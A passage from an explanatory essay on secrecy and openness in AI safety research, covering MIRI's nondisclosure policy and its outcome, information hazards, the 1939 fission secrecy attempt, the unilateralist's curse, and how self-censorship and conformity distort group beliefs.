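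Karnofsky also described more hostile readers. Opponents of a policy could use a detailed explanation of a grant to anticipate what its recipients would do, and some might harass the staff. On AI, Open Philanthropy risked appearing alarmist and hostile to technology to some readers, and obsessed with technology and overconfident to others. A bad reputation might discourage applicants and partners and make well-informed people less willing to give advice. If Karnofsky (2017), in *Some Thoughts on Public Discourse*, was right that nearly all the useful criticism came from such people, publication could leave Open Philanthropy with much less of it. However, he presented this as a risk and gave no example of an adviser who had withdrawn.

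Open Philanthropy stopped writing in detail about every grant, but it kept a public database with the date, amount and recipient of nearly all of them. It also continued to publish annual reviews and explanations of its major decisions. Karnofsky expected this to preserve essentially all of the benefit, because Open Philanthropy's main aim in publishing was to help people understand how it thought and why it made its major choices. But an organisation that chooses which decisions to explain can avoid explaining the embarrassing ones.

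### MIRI closes its research

MIRI, the former Singularity Institute, went much further in November 2018 and made most of its research "nondisclosed-by-default". Nate Soares (2018), its executive director, explained in *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions* that results would stay inside MIRI unless somebody explicitly decided to release them, usually because they expected a particular benefit to safety.

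The policy mainly protected a programme that had begun in 2017. Developers train most modern AI systems by gradient descent, which makes many small adjustments until the system performs well. The resulting system is very hard to understand. MIRI wanted a different foundation that people could understand from the start, and its researchers were writing software to test their intuitions about this. Soares called the goal "deconfusion", by which he meant being able to think about a subject without constantly talking nonsense by accident.

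MIRI chose not to publish partly because it felt short of time. Soares thought that AGI might come soon and would probably cause a catastrophe if nobody understood it better by then. Many other groups were already trying to persuade and recruit people, so he thought MIRI would do more good by working directly on the problem. Time that researchers spent on exposition would take away from that work.

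Soares also doubted that outsiders would gain much from unfinished ideas. The physicist Michael Faraday recorded his discoveries about electricity in hundreds of pages of notes, which James Clerk Maxwell later condensed into a few equations. Soares argued that most scientists could safely wait for the equations. He added that MIRI's published theories were of no practical use to AI engineers, and that he often met people who had read its papers and badly misunderstood why they were written. One supporter agreed. He had spent a long time trying to follow MIRI's early work, thought most of that effort was wasted, and understood the ideas only when two MIRI researchers later explained them clearly.

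The analogy also supports publishing, since by Soares's own account Maxwell found his equations by reading Faraday's work. Rough notes may be useless to nearly everyone and still be very useful to one reader, whom the author cannot always identify beforehand. Critics of the policy said that students who hoped to join MIRI could no longer prepare by reading its current work, and that someone planning a dissertation on a related subject was afraid of spending years on results MIRI already had. Soares himself wrote that working on one MIRI paper had made its authors less confused, so researchers who save time by not writing up their work also lose some of the thinking that writing involves.

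The policy also freed researchers from justifying their intuitions to a wide audience. Soares observed that isolated people had often done the early work in a science, and that startup founders valued working out of sight. He did not consider this a major reason by itself, which seems wise, since people remember the isolated scientists who succeeded and forget those who failed.

There was also a fear that a real advance in understanding AI would help people build more powerful systems. Nobody could tell early on which ideas would do this, so Soares favoured long delays before publishing.

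Outsiders could not easily have seen how this fear affected the researchers. According to Soares, many of them avoided promising ideas because they had not yet worked out whether the ideas were safe to share. MIRI then set up "closed" rooms and retreats, where everyone knew that nothing would leave without a long process and general agreement. Researchers reported that they could think more freely there and discuss a wider range of ideas. The new policy let them share an idea with colleagues before working out whether it was safe to make public.

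This is the most interesting argument for the policy, but the only evidence for it is the researchers' own reports, including Soares's. He did not report how many ideas closed and open sessions had produced, or give an outsider's judgement of their quality. Retreats may also help for other reasons. MIRI later said that small research retreats seemed unusually productive, and attributed much of their energy to their novelty and limited length. And people who feel free to think may just be hearing fewer objections rather than having better ideas.

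Soares acknowledged that secrecy would make it harder for MIRI to recruit and assess researchers, get feedback from visitors and other scientists, and raise money. Other researchers would benefit less from MIRI's work, and secrecy would be a nuisance to administer and socially awkward. He expected to offset some of the damage to recruitment but to bear most of the other drawbacks in full. He thought MIRI could manage this in 2018 because it had more money than before and no longer saw outreach as its main strength. On balance, he expected MIRI to work significantly faster.

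The policy allowed exceptions. One researcher who joined MIRI arranged to keep his work public by default because he wanted to collaborate with people at other laboratories. A defender of the policy said that a project's members could publish without much bureaucracy if they all thought the results should obviously be public.

### The outcome

In December 2019 MIRI felt that the new research was making steady progress, although the concrete results had been disappointing. A year later, MIRI's *December 2020 Newsletter* (2020) announced that it was scaling the work back. In MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), Soares said that the private project he had been most excited about had "largely failed", in the sense that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main focus. He did not know whether to blame their execution, the difficulty of the subject or a flaw in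 the theory. Some staff left, some tried to rescue the research and others moved on to different experiments.

The researchers gave up partly because the work was going too slowly. That counts against the policy of keeping research private, which was supposed to speed it up, though nobody knows how fast the same people would have worked in public.

MIRI still published some of its research. In 2020 its researchers released new theories of agency and of reasoning under uncertainty, as well as a survey of 11 proposals for building safe AI. But MIRI warned that its public work was unrepresentative of its research as a whole, so its papers were a poor basis for judging the organisation.

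MIRI continued to attract funding despite its secrecy, at least at first. In 2020 it reported about $6.4 million in support, over two thirds of it from Open Philanthropy, and spent slightly more than $7.4 million. When MIRI appealed to the public for money in 2025, a commenter asked for a list of its recent results and their costs. The commenter suggested that withholding most of its work might suit large private donors but was a poor way to raise money from everyone else.

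In the discussion of *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser*, an employee giving a personal opinion said the research push was the right bet but had produced essentially nothing. The employee dated the push to 2020 and 2021, apparently meaning the last part of the same effort.

By then MIRI had changed its strategy. In 2023 it turned towards persuading governments to agree on a halt to the development of AI more intelligent than humans, and by early 2024 it expected policy and communications to take priority over research. Its leaders had lost hope that anyone would solve the technical problem in time, and the public had taken their warnings more seriously than they expected. The new strategy required MIRI to explain itself to a broad audience, which Soares had deliberately given up in 2018. One staff member also argued for sharing more because Yudkowsky and Soares were no longer concentrating on technical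 research, so they had fewer valuable projects to put aside when explaining their views.

### Secrecy between colleagues

MIRI began restricting information internally before it announced its policy. Jessica Taylor, a researcher there from 2015 to 2017, described the change in *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR*. (CFAR, the Center for Applied Rationality, was a closely connected charity.) Early in 2017, many people at MIRI came to believe that AGI might be only 5 to 15 years away, and the organisation became very secretive. Taylor learned almost nothing about many of her colleagues' projects. She and other researchers were told not to ask each other what they were working on, because the question might force someone to reveal that they had a secret project. Instead, they were to talk to an executive, who could put people with similar projects in touch.

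Taylor also recalled pressure not to write a blog post estimating when AGI would arrive, on the grounds that open discussion would bring it closer. She found it hard to object to the secrecy when she felt unable to talk about the institution. For a long time she worried that just following certain lines of thought might do terrible harm. Soares reported almost the opposite from the closed rooms, where a promise of secrecy had made people less afraid of their own ideas. Both accounts could be accurate, since secrecy may relax colleagues when it protects what they say to each other but make them more anxious when it stops them from speaking.

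Soares replied that he thought Taylor was truthfully reporting her experiences as she remembered them, but that he felt misunderstood on several claims. He said they had regularly miscommunicated before she left. His examples concerned some of Yudkowsky's tweets and a plan for using advanced AI, so they are little help in judging how the secrecy rules affected people. Taylor had a mental health crisis in 2017, and in *Occupational Infohazards* she answered critics who thought she had left out its real cause. Her account is good evidence that the rules existed and of how one researcher felt about them, but weak evidence that they made anyone ill.

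Other people disagreed about whether the rules were sensible. Several commenters pointed out that military and intelligence organisations routinely tell employees only what they need for their own work. This limits the damage when somebody makes a mistake, as even trustworthy people eventually will. One added that it may be too late to introduce such rules once a project has a dangerous secret. A critic replied that a ban on asking questions protected very little, since it hid only who had a secret project, and that MIRI could have let people say they had one without saying what it was.

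The rules also reduced the number of colleagues who could check each other's work. In the example from section 2, ten colleagues together caught 97 per cent of the flaws that insiders can see. If secrecy means that only two know about the work, they catch 51 per cent. This loss is more serious for a project that has already given up outside feedback, because internal review is the only check it has left.

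A researcher on a private project that involved Soares missed having feedback. The team had feared that sharing its ideas might speed up dangerous AI even if the project achieved nothing. Once the work had produced definite research directions, the researcher wanted the project to become less private, because the team could then get comments by sharing only the technical ideas.

### What outsiders can infer

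When MIRI announced its policy, Jack Clark, then policy director of OpenAI, told Axios that the step was useful if only because it would generate data about the consequences (*Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent*). It produced little such data. Outsiders know that the programme's leaders lost confidence in it, which is credible because an organisation that depends on donations has little reason to invent a failure, but they do not know whether secrecy contributed to that failure.

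Most attempts to rebuild a field from its foundations probably fail, whether or not anyone publishes. Suppose that 90 per cent of open programmes this ambitious fail, and that an observer is undecided between two views, that secrecy makes no difference and that it raises the failure rate to 95 per cent. After one closed programme fails, the likelihood ratio is:

0.95 / 0.90 = about 1.06

The observer's belief that secrecy does harm should rise from 50 to about 51 per cent. The figures are invented, but the change will be similarly small whenever failure was likely with or without secrecy. MIRI's experience is therefore very weak evidence for or against closed research in general.

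Outsiders also cannot tell what the programme found. Its leaders evidently found no method for safe AI that they trusted enough to pursue, but they may have learned something that would help others build more powerful systems, or nothing useful at all. Yudkowsky's earlier writings gave readers some evidence of his ability, but not of whether the later research was making progress.

The most useful thing to know would be why the work failed. Other researchers should avoid the theory if it was wrong, but they might succeed with it if MIRI just carried it out badly. Soares could not say which was the case, and nobody outside MIRI can help him find out without the technical details. MIRI had some reason to keep those details private in 2020, since part of the staff still hoped to rescue the work. But as long as the details stay private, another team could spend years on the same approach without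 learning where MIRI got stuck.

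## When publishing a true result does harm

MIRI made its research private partly because of an information hazard, the chance that its advances would help others build more powerful systems. In *Information Hazards* (2011), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined the term broadly enough to include true information that has not yet spread but might.

A true result can do harm even if a project keeps it private, because it can leak. Bostrom pointed out that a country's military discoveries tend to reach its enemies through spies and imitation, so the country may end up facing its own inventions in war. A safety project likewise takes on some risk by doing the research, before it decides whether to publish.

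Three of the many types of information hazard that Bostrom listed matter most here. A data hazard comes from specific material that someone can use directly, such as a blueprint. For an AI project this might be code, a training procedure or the trained model. An idea hazard comes from a general idea without the details. A capable team may only need to hear that an approach is promising, and proof that something is possible can be enough to start others trying. An attention hazard comes from drawing attention to something that is already public. People who want to do harm have many options to search through, and a list of the dangers that most worry defenders narrows the search.

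Withholding the code protects against a data hazard but does little about an idea hazard, because announcing that a method works already gives away the idea. Because of attention hazards, the fact that information is already public does not fully justify publicising it. Nonlinear, an organisation that helps start projects meant to benefit the long-term future, warns in its notes on the subject that very few people may know something that anyone could look up.

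One writer on the Effective Altruism Forum proposed discussing possible catastrophes openly but leaving out the technical details. The writer argued that society can only prepare for dangers it has heard of, while an attacker needs to know of only one. A commenter who worked on biological risks disagreed, arguing that sometimes the hard step is seeing that a technology could be misused at all, and the details are easy after that. The commenter added that many criminals are unsophisticated and would never have had the idea themselves. The commenter preferred to tell only the few people who could reduce the danger, who in biology are mostly easy to identify. That may be harder in AI, where the relevant people work for competing companies.

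Secrecy can attract attention too. Bostrom's example is *Spycatcher*, a rather dull book that became a bestseller in the 1980s after the British government tried to ban it. According to Nonlinear's notes, people discussing such backfires keep citing the same ten or so examples, and successful suppression goes unnoticed, so nobody knows how common backfires are. A backfire is probably less likely if a project never mentions a result than if it publishes a paper and then withdraws it.

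### Szilard's attempt to keep fission quiet

In 1939 a few physicists tried to contain an information hazard before any government had asked them to. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian who had fled the Nazis, had worried for years about a nuclear chain reaction, in which each atom that splits releases particles called neutrons, which split more atoms. That January he learned that uranium atoms can split. If they released enough neutrons when they split, someone might be able to build a bomb, and Szilard did not want Germany to find this out from a journal.

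*Scientists with a secret* (Weart, 1976) draws on interviews and the physicists' papers to reconstruct what followed. Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, replied "Nuts!" when Szilard suggested secrecy. Both men thought they were being cautious. Fermi wanted to play down a possibility he considered remote, while Szilard wanted to assume the worst and prepare for it.

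Szilard recalled in *The Intellectual Migration* that he wrote to Frédéric Joliot in Paris on 2 February. He proposed that British, French and American physicists discuss the question privately and publish nothing if uranium did release neutrons. He added that a cable might follow. Fermi wrote to Joliot two days later about his own work on uranium and did not mention secrecy. When weeks passed with no cable, Joliot's team assumed Szilard had dropped the idea, and in March they published the finding that splitting uranium releases neutrons.

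The Columbia physicists had just found the same thing, and German troops had just occupied what was left of Czechoslovakia. Szilard and Edward Teller pressed Fermi again. Fermi considered publication basic to scientific morality, but he accepted the majority's view and asked the journal to hold the Columbia papers. Szilard's friends then proposed a wider scheme. Physicists would send papers to journals as usual, to establish who had been first, but the journals would delay printing them. Meanwhile, laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts.

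Two prominent British physicists promised their support. A group in Washington working on the same problem agreed to hold back its future papers. Niels Bohr went along with the plan, although he doubted anyone could keep such a secret from military experts. Joliot refused in early April, and the Columbia physicists gave up and published.

His team later remembered several reasons for refusing. Joliot believed in the international fellowship of scientists. The French feared losing credit, and then funding, to people who did publish. They did not expect everyone to honour an unprecedented pact that seemed to come from two refugees. They also thought that manuscripts would leak and that German scientists already understood the importance of the subject. A press release had also wrongly claimed that Americans had announced the French result first. *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth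 Report)*, the US government's official history, says only that Joliot apparently refused because one American letter had gone to a journal before all the Americans had joined. Weart's account is more convincing because it draws on the people who made the decision.

On 22 April the French published an estimate that each splitting atom releases between three and four neutrons. The true figure is about 2.5, but the paper persuaded many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. Scientists in Britain and Germany alerted their governments, and Weart thinks the paper set off official research in both countries and perhaps in the Soviet Union. The paper contained no design, so it was an idea hazard in Bostrom's sense. It also did Germany's opponents some good, since it alerted the British.

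#### The censorship of 1940

Szilard kept trying to limit publication after war broke out. He held back his own paper on nuclear reactors and persuaded several other physicists to do the same. He also suggested paying young physicists extra if they gave up publications, since they had not yet established their reputations. A government committee did nothing, and an admiral who attended one of its meetings suggested that the scientists censor themselves.

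In June 1940 two physicists at Berkeley published a result without noticing that it was relevant to weapons, and colleagues as far away as Britain protested. Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin then persuaded journal editors to send him papers on fission before printing them. A committee of physicists read the papers, released the harmless ones and showed the rest only to a limited number of researchers. Breit expected to publish the withheld papers eventually, with their original dates, so their authors would get credit. The scheme was voluntary, and within a few weeks it covered all American work on fission. One leading physicist told Breit that he would have opposed such a scheme six months earlier, when the war seemed further away.

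The effect of the secrecy is less clear. Weart thought the most important secret might have been Fermi's measurement showing that graphite, a form of carbon, could be used in a reactor. German scientists wrongly rejected carbon after making their own measurement, so seeing Fermi's figure might have corrected their mistake.

Later research makes this less likely. *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II* (2024) argues that the Americans also came close to rejecting graphite. According to a summary from the physics journal EPJ D, both sides used incorrect figures, and German graphite contained more of a harmful impurity because of its raw material. The researchers conclude that Germany made a rational choice given the graphite it had. Fermi's figure might still have encouraged the Germans to look for purer material, but keeping it secret probably mattered less than Weart believed.

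### One release is enough

Szilard's first scheme failed because secrecy required every laboratory to cooperate, so a single refusal was enough to end it. Philosophers call this kind of problem the unilateralist's curse. Suppose five groups each have the same result, and publishing it would do more harm than good. If each group judges independently and has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly deciding that the result is safe to release, the chance that at least one of them makes that mistake is about 41 per cent.

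Chance that all five keep it closed: 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = about 0.59

Chance that at least one releases it: 1 − 0.59 = about 0.41

If five groups each judge correctly nine times out of ten, the result still gets out 41 per cent of the time. With ten groups the figure is 65 per cent, and with twenty it is 88 per cent. This can happen even if no group is reckless or malicious. Section 2 applied the same formula to reviewers, where it takes only one person noticing an error to help, but here it takes only one group making an error to do harm.

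The usual remedy is to consult the others and follow their collective judgement. If the five groups vote and the majority decides, a harmful release needs at least three of them to be wrong:

10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ = about 0.009

That is less than 1 per cent. Requiring all five groups to agree to a release would reduce the risk further, to one in 100,000, but it would give every group a veto. If a useful result is safe and each group has a 10 per cent chance of thinking it dangerous, at least one group would block it 41 per cent of the time.

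A group that cannot hold a vote can still learn from what others have done. Suppose it starts with even odds that a release is safe, and that every group's judgement is right 90 per cent of the time. Its own view that the release is safe multiplies the odds by 9. If it then learns that four other groups considered the same result and held it back, it should divide the odds by 9 four times:

9 × (1/9)⁴ = 1/729

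The group should then stay silent too, however sure it felt at first. But this works only if the others considered the result, because the silence of groups that never discovered it is no evidence of danger.

Consulting people about a dangerous result has its own risks, because any of them could leak it or decide to publish it themselves. People outside the established groups may also have nobody to ask. In the Effective Altruism Forum discussion, one participant had struggled to get anyone to talk about their ideas, and expected most new ideas to come from outsiders like them.

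Voting also helps less when groups share a blind spot. If all five rely on the same argument, and it has a 10 per cent chance of being wrong, the chance of a harmful release is 10 per cent whether or not they vote. That is lower than the 41 per cent chance when groups err independently and don't vote. A vote works only if each group is willing to lose it, as Fermi was in March 1939.

### Who gains more from a publication

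*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) suggests that groups judge whether a release would do harm by comparing how much it would help people who want to misuse a technology with how much it would help people who want to prevent misuse.

How much a publication helps attackers depends on whether they would have got the knowledge anyway, by discovering it or hearing it from each other, and on whether they can understand and use it. The people who gain most are able to apply a result but not to find it themselves. Shevlane and Dafoe call this range the "Goldilocks zone". Who falls into it depends on what the project releases. A scientific insight helps strong teams that narrowly missed it. Code is more useful to weaker programmers who could not rebuild it from the paper, and a trained model helps people who cannot afford to train their own. A project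 can therefore release some of these and withhold the others.

Researchers often justify publishing by saying that another group will soon publish the same thing. Shevlane and Dafoe think they should ignore this and ask what decision they would want the whole field to make, because otherwise each group can use the others as an excuse. Nonlinear's notes advise the reverse, at least for powerful information. They recommend working out how many others already know it or soon will and, if many do, trying to control how people use it rather than hide it. That seems more realistic for a single project with no influence over its rivals. But a project can sometimes change what its rivals do. Szilard argued in 1939, though the Americans never tested it, that Joliot would have to give in if Columbia went on withholding its papers, because the Americans could read his results and he could not read theirs.

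A publication helps defenders if it tells them something new, a good defence exists, and they can implement that defence without too much expense. Shevlane and Dafoe's examples show how much this varies between fields.

| What someone publishes | Is there a good defence? | How does it reach the people at risk? |
|---|---|---|
| A flaw in software | Usually, and often within weeks | Automatic updates |
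| A flaw in master-key locks | Only giving up master keys | Someone has to change the locks in each building |
| Nuclear engineering research in the 1960s | No adequate one | Not applicable |
| A program that can imitate a person's voice | Partly, by detecting artificial speech | Someone has to monitor calls, pay for the system and deal with false alarms |

#### Why software is a poor guide to AI

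Much of the early debate about AI borrowed its rules from computer security. In February 2019 OpenAI announced a language model called GPT-2 but delayed releasing the largest versions because people might use them to mass-produce fake news and reviews. OpenAI called this an experiment in "responsible disclosure", a computer security term. Its critics drew on computer security too. Two master's students at Brown University built and released their own version to show that holding back the original was futile. A team at the University of Washington published Grover, a model designed to write fake news, arguing that defenders need to study an attack before they can stop it.

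These arguments make sense for software. Attackers have a good chance of finding a given flaw on their own, so keeping it secret gives little protection. Once the developer knows about the flaw, it can usually fix the problem completely and send the fix to every user.

AI misuse more often exploits how people live and work. Criminals once used artificial speech to impersonate a chief executive on the telephone, which worked because people recognise each other by voice. A software update cannot remove this habit, and most people would not want to give it up. Warning the public about fake text has a similar drawback, because people may begin to distrust true reports too.

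Automatic detection helps only up to a point. The Grover team filtered the model's articles through a detector and found that the ones that got past it were harder to recognise, unless the detector could train on many examples of them. An attacker with access to the detector could do the same filtering.

Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publication increases misuse in a significant fraction of AI cases, and more often than in computer security. They offer no measurements, and their examples date from before chatbots became common. Software may also be a less reassuring example than it was in 2020, because a quick update no longer solves the problem if AI models can find flaws faster than programmers can repair them. This risk may be why Anthropic thought it irresponsible to release Claude Mythos Preview widely (see section 4).

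The comparison leaves out the general benefits of science, such as economic growth, so a project might reasonably publish something that slightly increases misuse. It also assumes an attacker, while safety projects often worry more about careless builders. Shevlane and Dafoe think similar reasoning applies to accidents, except that the danger then lies in a defect of the technology, which the researchers may be able to correct before they publish.

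### What a project can be open about

Careless developers are more dangerous when they are in a hurry. Bostrom (2017) later argued in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* that openness could make the race to build advanced AI closer. If every developer has the same algorithms and code, only computing power and data separate them, so the leader's advantage shrinks.

Suppose the leading project is nine months ahead, and needs six months after its system works to build and test the controls. It can stop for those six months and still be first. If its publications have reduced the lead to three months, a rival, perhaps one that skips the controls, will overtake it if it stops. A project with a small lead also risks losing it by using controls that make its system slower or weaker. Bostrom added that when many developers are close behind, at least one of them is likely to go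 ahead without adequate safeguards.

Openness also lets outsiders help with safety. Bostrom thought that people deceive themselves more easily about whether a system is safe than about what it can do, because feedback on capabilities is clearer, so outside criticism should improve safety work more than it improves capabilities. Outsiders might also be more willing than a company's own staff to work on safety, which benefits everyone. But he noted that this second argument may reverse for an exceptionally altruistic group, whose members might care more about safety than outsiders do. A safety project is likely to see itself as such a group, whether or not it is one.

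He therefore considered each kind of openness separately. He saw almost no objection to sharing safety methods and analyses of risk, provided they do not reveal too much about other things. Openness about goals and governance also seemed good to him, since rivals who expect to share in a project's success have less reason to race against it. He found openness about capabilities more mixed, because it helps governments and the public prepare but may also show competitors how close they are. Publishing scientific results and code concerned him most, especially near the end of a race. It matters less early on, because most of what a project publishes then would have spread by the final stage anyway.

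This suggests that a project could begin open and close later. Bostrom saw that such a project would lose one of the main benefits of openness, because a policy it can reverse is not a credible promise to share advanced AI with everyone. He described openness as part of OpenAI's brand identity, and by 2019 OpenAI was delaying the release of its largest language model.

The argument about races is plausible, but Bostrom called his analysis preliminary and did not estimate how much publication reduces a lead. He mentioned that ideas also spread when staff and interns move between companies. If most ideas spread that way, a project that stops publishing will protect less of its lead than it expects.

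### Does safety research speed up capabilities?

Bostrom approves of sharing safety methods, provided they reveal little that helps to build more powerful systems. In 2024 a post on LessWrong argued that hardly any safety research meets this condition. Far more people and money go into making AI powerful than into making it safe, so when a result is useful to both groups, the larger one gains more. The author wanted researchers to ask whether a result helps safety more than it helps capabilities, not just whether it helps safety.

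The post urged people to stop publishing ideas about AI, including interpretability research, which studies what happens inside trained models. It said they should share such work only with trusted safety researchers, or with nobody, because, as the author admitted, no system for sharing it privately existed. The author made an exception for much of the work on what goals an AI should have, as opposed to how to give it those goals, but thought even this might backfire if irresponsible people used it.

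Several people replied that it is very hard to advance AI capabilities by accident. AI companies already have more ideas than they can test, and they ignore most of them unless experiments show they work. Someone who has never worked near the frontier may also overestimate how new an idea is. On this view, a speculative essay does little harm, but researchers should be cautious about publishing even a small trick that demonstrably makes training cheaper.

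#### A rough calculation

One commenter noted that at least ten times as many people were working on capabilities as on safety. So even if every safety researcher switched to capabilities and was as good at it as the people already there, capabilities progress would speed up by at most about 10 per cent. Publishing safety research should speed it up by much less than that, so staying silent would not be worth it if it halved the speed of safety work.

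In the worst case, safety papers speed up capabilities by the full 10 per cent and dangerous AI arrives in ten years. If safety researchers stopped publishing, it would arrive in eleven.

With publication: 10 years at full speed = 10 years' worth of safety work

Without publication: 11 years at half speed = 5.5 years' worth

If not publishing halved the speed of safety research, it would have to double the time available just to break even, so safety papers would have to be responsible for half of all progress in capabilities. But the commenter made up the half-speed figure to illustrate the point. If safety researchers can share work privately and lose only 5 per cent of their speed, not publishing breaks even once their papers speed up capabilities by a little over 5 per cent. Whether silence is worthwhile therefore depends on how well private sharing works, which varies a lot between a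 large laboratory and a student working alone.

The calculation also treats safety researchers as average contributors, but a few results may matter far more than the rest. The usual example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. One participant said that this safety research had allowed OpenAI to turn odd text predictors into a useful product. The commenter who did the calculation was sceptical. They accepted that people concerned about safety might have brought dangerous AI closer, but thought that direct work on capabilities was responsible.

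If the method did have this effect, it did so partly by attracting investment. Another commenter argued that research that makes AI more obedient in the short term also makes it easier to sell, so companies invest more in building it. A method can do harm this way even if capabilities researchers learn nothing from it about making models more intelligent. But a safety method also does little good if no company will use it because it makes a product worse.

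#### Evidence that nobody can show

Critics asked the author for examples of safety papers that had advanced capabilities. One reader who agreed with the post replied that giving examples would defeat the post's purpose by drawing attention to them. This is consistent, because Bostrom's attention hazard covers published work too, but withholding the examples makes the claim almost impossible to check. One critic suggested that a trusted third party could check the claim against the examples without revealing them.

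Others worried that silence would make researchers afraid even to think about capabilities, much as Taylor had become afraid of certain lines of thought at MIRI. One commenter thought it undignified for a civilisation to face such a problem with its best people working in paranoid secrecy. Some of the author's critics still agreed that people who find a way to make training more efficient should think carefully before publishing it. They suggested that safety researchers form small, high-trust groups, discuss results there first, and publish more widely only after considering who else might use them.

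Both sides were mostly guessing about how much safety research helps capabilities. A researcher could start to measure this by counting how often capabilities papers cite safety papers. But a team may cite a result it did not need, and the count would miss safety results that companies use in unpublished work.

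## How self-censorship distorts what a group believes

Frightened people hold back the findings that would get them into trouble, and these mostly support the same conclusion. Withholding them therefore pushes readers towards a particular mistake, whereas withholding results at random would only leave readers knowing less. LessWrong's *Filtered Evidence* uses that phrase for evidence that somebody has selected because it supports or opposes a claim.

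Suppose ten studies have tested whether a method is safe, and five are favourable and five adverse. Each favourable study doubles the odds that the method is safe, and each adverse study halves them. A reader who starts out thinking the method is 50 per cent likely to be safe should still think so after reading all ten. But if four research teams withhold their adverse results, the reader sees five favourable studies and one adverse, and the odds rise to 16 to 1, or about 94 per cent.

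All ten published: 2⁵ × (1/2)⁵ = 1, or 50 per cent

Four adverse studies withheld: 2⁵ × 1/2 = 16, or 94 per cent

A reader who suspects that some studies are missing can try to correct for them, but the result depends on how many the reader thinks are missing.

| Adverse studies the reader thinks are missing | Odds that the method is safe | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16 to 1 | 94% |
| Two | 4 to 1 | 80% |
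| Four | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| Six | 1 to 4 | 20% |

The six papers are the same in every row, so rereading them will not help. The reader needs to know how many studies exist, and the frightened authors are hiding that number. Suspicion can also mislead readers when a field is honest. If only six studies had been done, a reader who assumed that four more were missing would stay at 50 per cent when the evidence justified 94.

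Davis (2019), in *Heads I Win, Tails?—Never Heard of Her*, gives a similar example with a coin that lands on its favoured side two thirds of the time. Somebody flips it ten times and truthfully reports that the fourth, sixth and ninth flips were heads. If they would have reported those three flips however they landed, the coin is 89 per cent likely to favour heads. If they report every head and no tails, the other seven flips were tails, and the probability that the coin favours heads is 6 per cent.

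Readers can often spot one biased reporter by comparing that person's account with everyone else's. But as Davis points out, this fails when all the reporters face the same pressure, because they leave out the same things. Asking more people then makes readers more confident without making them better informed.

Withholding four adverse studies as information hazards would mislead readers just as much as withholding them out of fear. Publishing none of the ten studies would do less damage, because readers would keep their estimate of 50 per cent and know that they had learned nothing.

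### One person's silence and everyone else's

People hide opinions as well as results. Preference falsification is the economist Timur Kuran's term for expressing a preference in public that differs from one's private preference. *Sparks and prairie fires* (Kuran, 1989) describes a trade-off between reputation and integrity. Supporting the popular side brings rewards, but pretending is uncomfortable, especially for people with strong views. As the opposition grows, joining it does less harm to a person's reputation, so each person has a threshold, the amount of visible opposition at which they will speak up too.

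Suppose ten researchers all privately doubt a method on which their laboratory's reputation depends. The first will object even if nobody else does. The second will object once one colleague has, the third once two have, and so on up to the tenth, who waits for nine. The first researcher's objection therefore leads the second to object, then the third, and soon all ten have objected.

Now suppose the first researcher's visa is up for renewal, and she decides to wait until one other person has spoken. Granovetter (1978), writing about riots, called people with a threshold of zero "instigators". She was the group's only instigator, so now nobody speaks. The ten have the same doubts as before, but the managers see unanimous support, and each researcher sees nine colleagues who seem content.

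Kuran wanted to explain why revolutions that look inevitable afterwards surprise nearly everyone at the time. In September 1977 the CIA judged Iran an island of stability, but the monarchy fell 16 months later. Even Ayatollah Khomeini, who led the revolution from exile, privately told associates in the spring of 1978 that the Shah would survive. Because people had kept quiet about their discontent, neither the government nor the discontented themselves knew how widespread it was.

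Kuran's theory is hard to test against history, because a sudden revolt and a long calm can both be signs of hidden discontent. It also fits a nation better than a laboratory, because it assumes that each person has too little influence to change the outcome and so thinks only about personal gains and losses. In a team of ten, one objection may well change a decision, which gives people a reason to object, but the managers will also know exactly who objected.

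A team is easier to investigate than a country, however. Kuran defines a private preference as the position someone would take in a secret ballot, and a project can hold such a ballot. Ten people could then admit to doubts that none of them raised in the meeting, without anyone having to speak up first.

A secret ballot may come too late to reveal hidden doubts. Kuran (1997), in *Private Truths, Public Lies*, argues that preference falsification corrupts public discussion and therefore knowledge, so people may come to sincerely accept what they once only pretended to accept. Living Economics describes this as "unthinkable" thoughts becoming "unthought". New recruits hear only the arguments for the official view. Once the original doubters have left, a secret ballot would show real agreement, but nobody would have reached it by weighing the evidence. This process is slower than the effect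 Soares described at MIRI, where researchers avoided ideas they might have to keep secret.

### Acting against one's own evidence

Conformity can mislead a group even if everyone shares all their data. Weatherall and O'Connor (2018), in *Conformity in Scientific Networks*, started from the kind of model that Zollman used (see section 3), in which researchers choose between two methods, run trials and learn from their neighbours' results. They added a wish to fit in. A researcher gets a small bonus, k, for every neighbour who uses the same method and loses the same amount for every neighbour who uses the other one:

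Value of a method = its estimated success rate + k × (neighbours using it − neighbours not using it)

Take a researcher whose nine colleagues all use the old method. She estimates that it works 50 per cent of the time and that the new one works 55 per cent of the time. If k is 0.01:

Old method: 0.50 + 0.01 × 9 = 0.59

New method: 0.55 − 0.01 × 9 = 0.46

She uses the old method, although she believes it is worse, so she produces no data on the new one and her colleagues never see the results that might have convinced them. No rule about publishing could recover these studies because, unlike the four finished studies that went missing in the earlier example, they never take place.

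Weatherall and O'Connor ran thousands of simulations in which ten researchers in randomly drawn networks chose between two methods, one that succeeded 50 per cent of the time and one that succeeded 55 per cent. The community settled on the better method in 96 per cent of runs when k was 0.0005, but in only 55 per cent when k was 0.1. When k was 1, all ten researchers ended up using the same method in 99 per cent of runs, but they all believed in that method in only about 16 per cent of runs. An outsider who saw the whole field using one method would therefore learn very little about what its members thought.

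The community did worse when it had more methods to choose from. With five methods and k at 0.5, it found the best one 19 per cent of the time, about as often as if it had picked at random. When its members had no wish to conform, it found the best one more than 88 per cent of the time.

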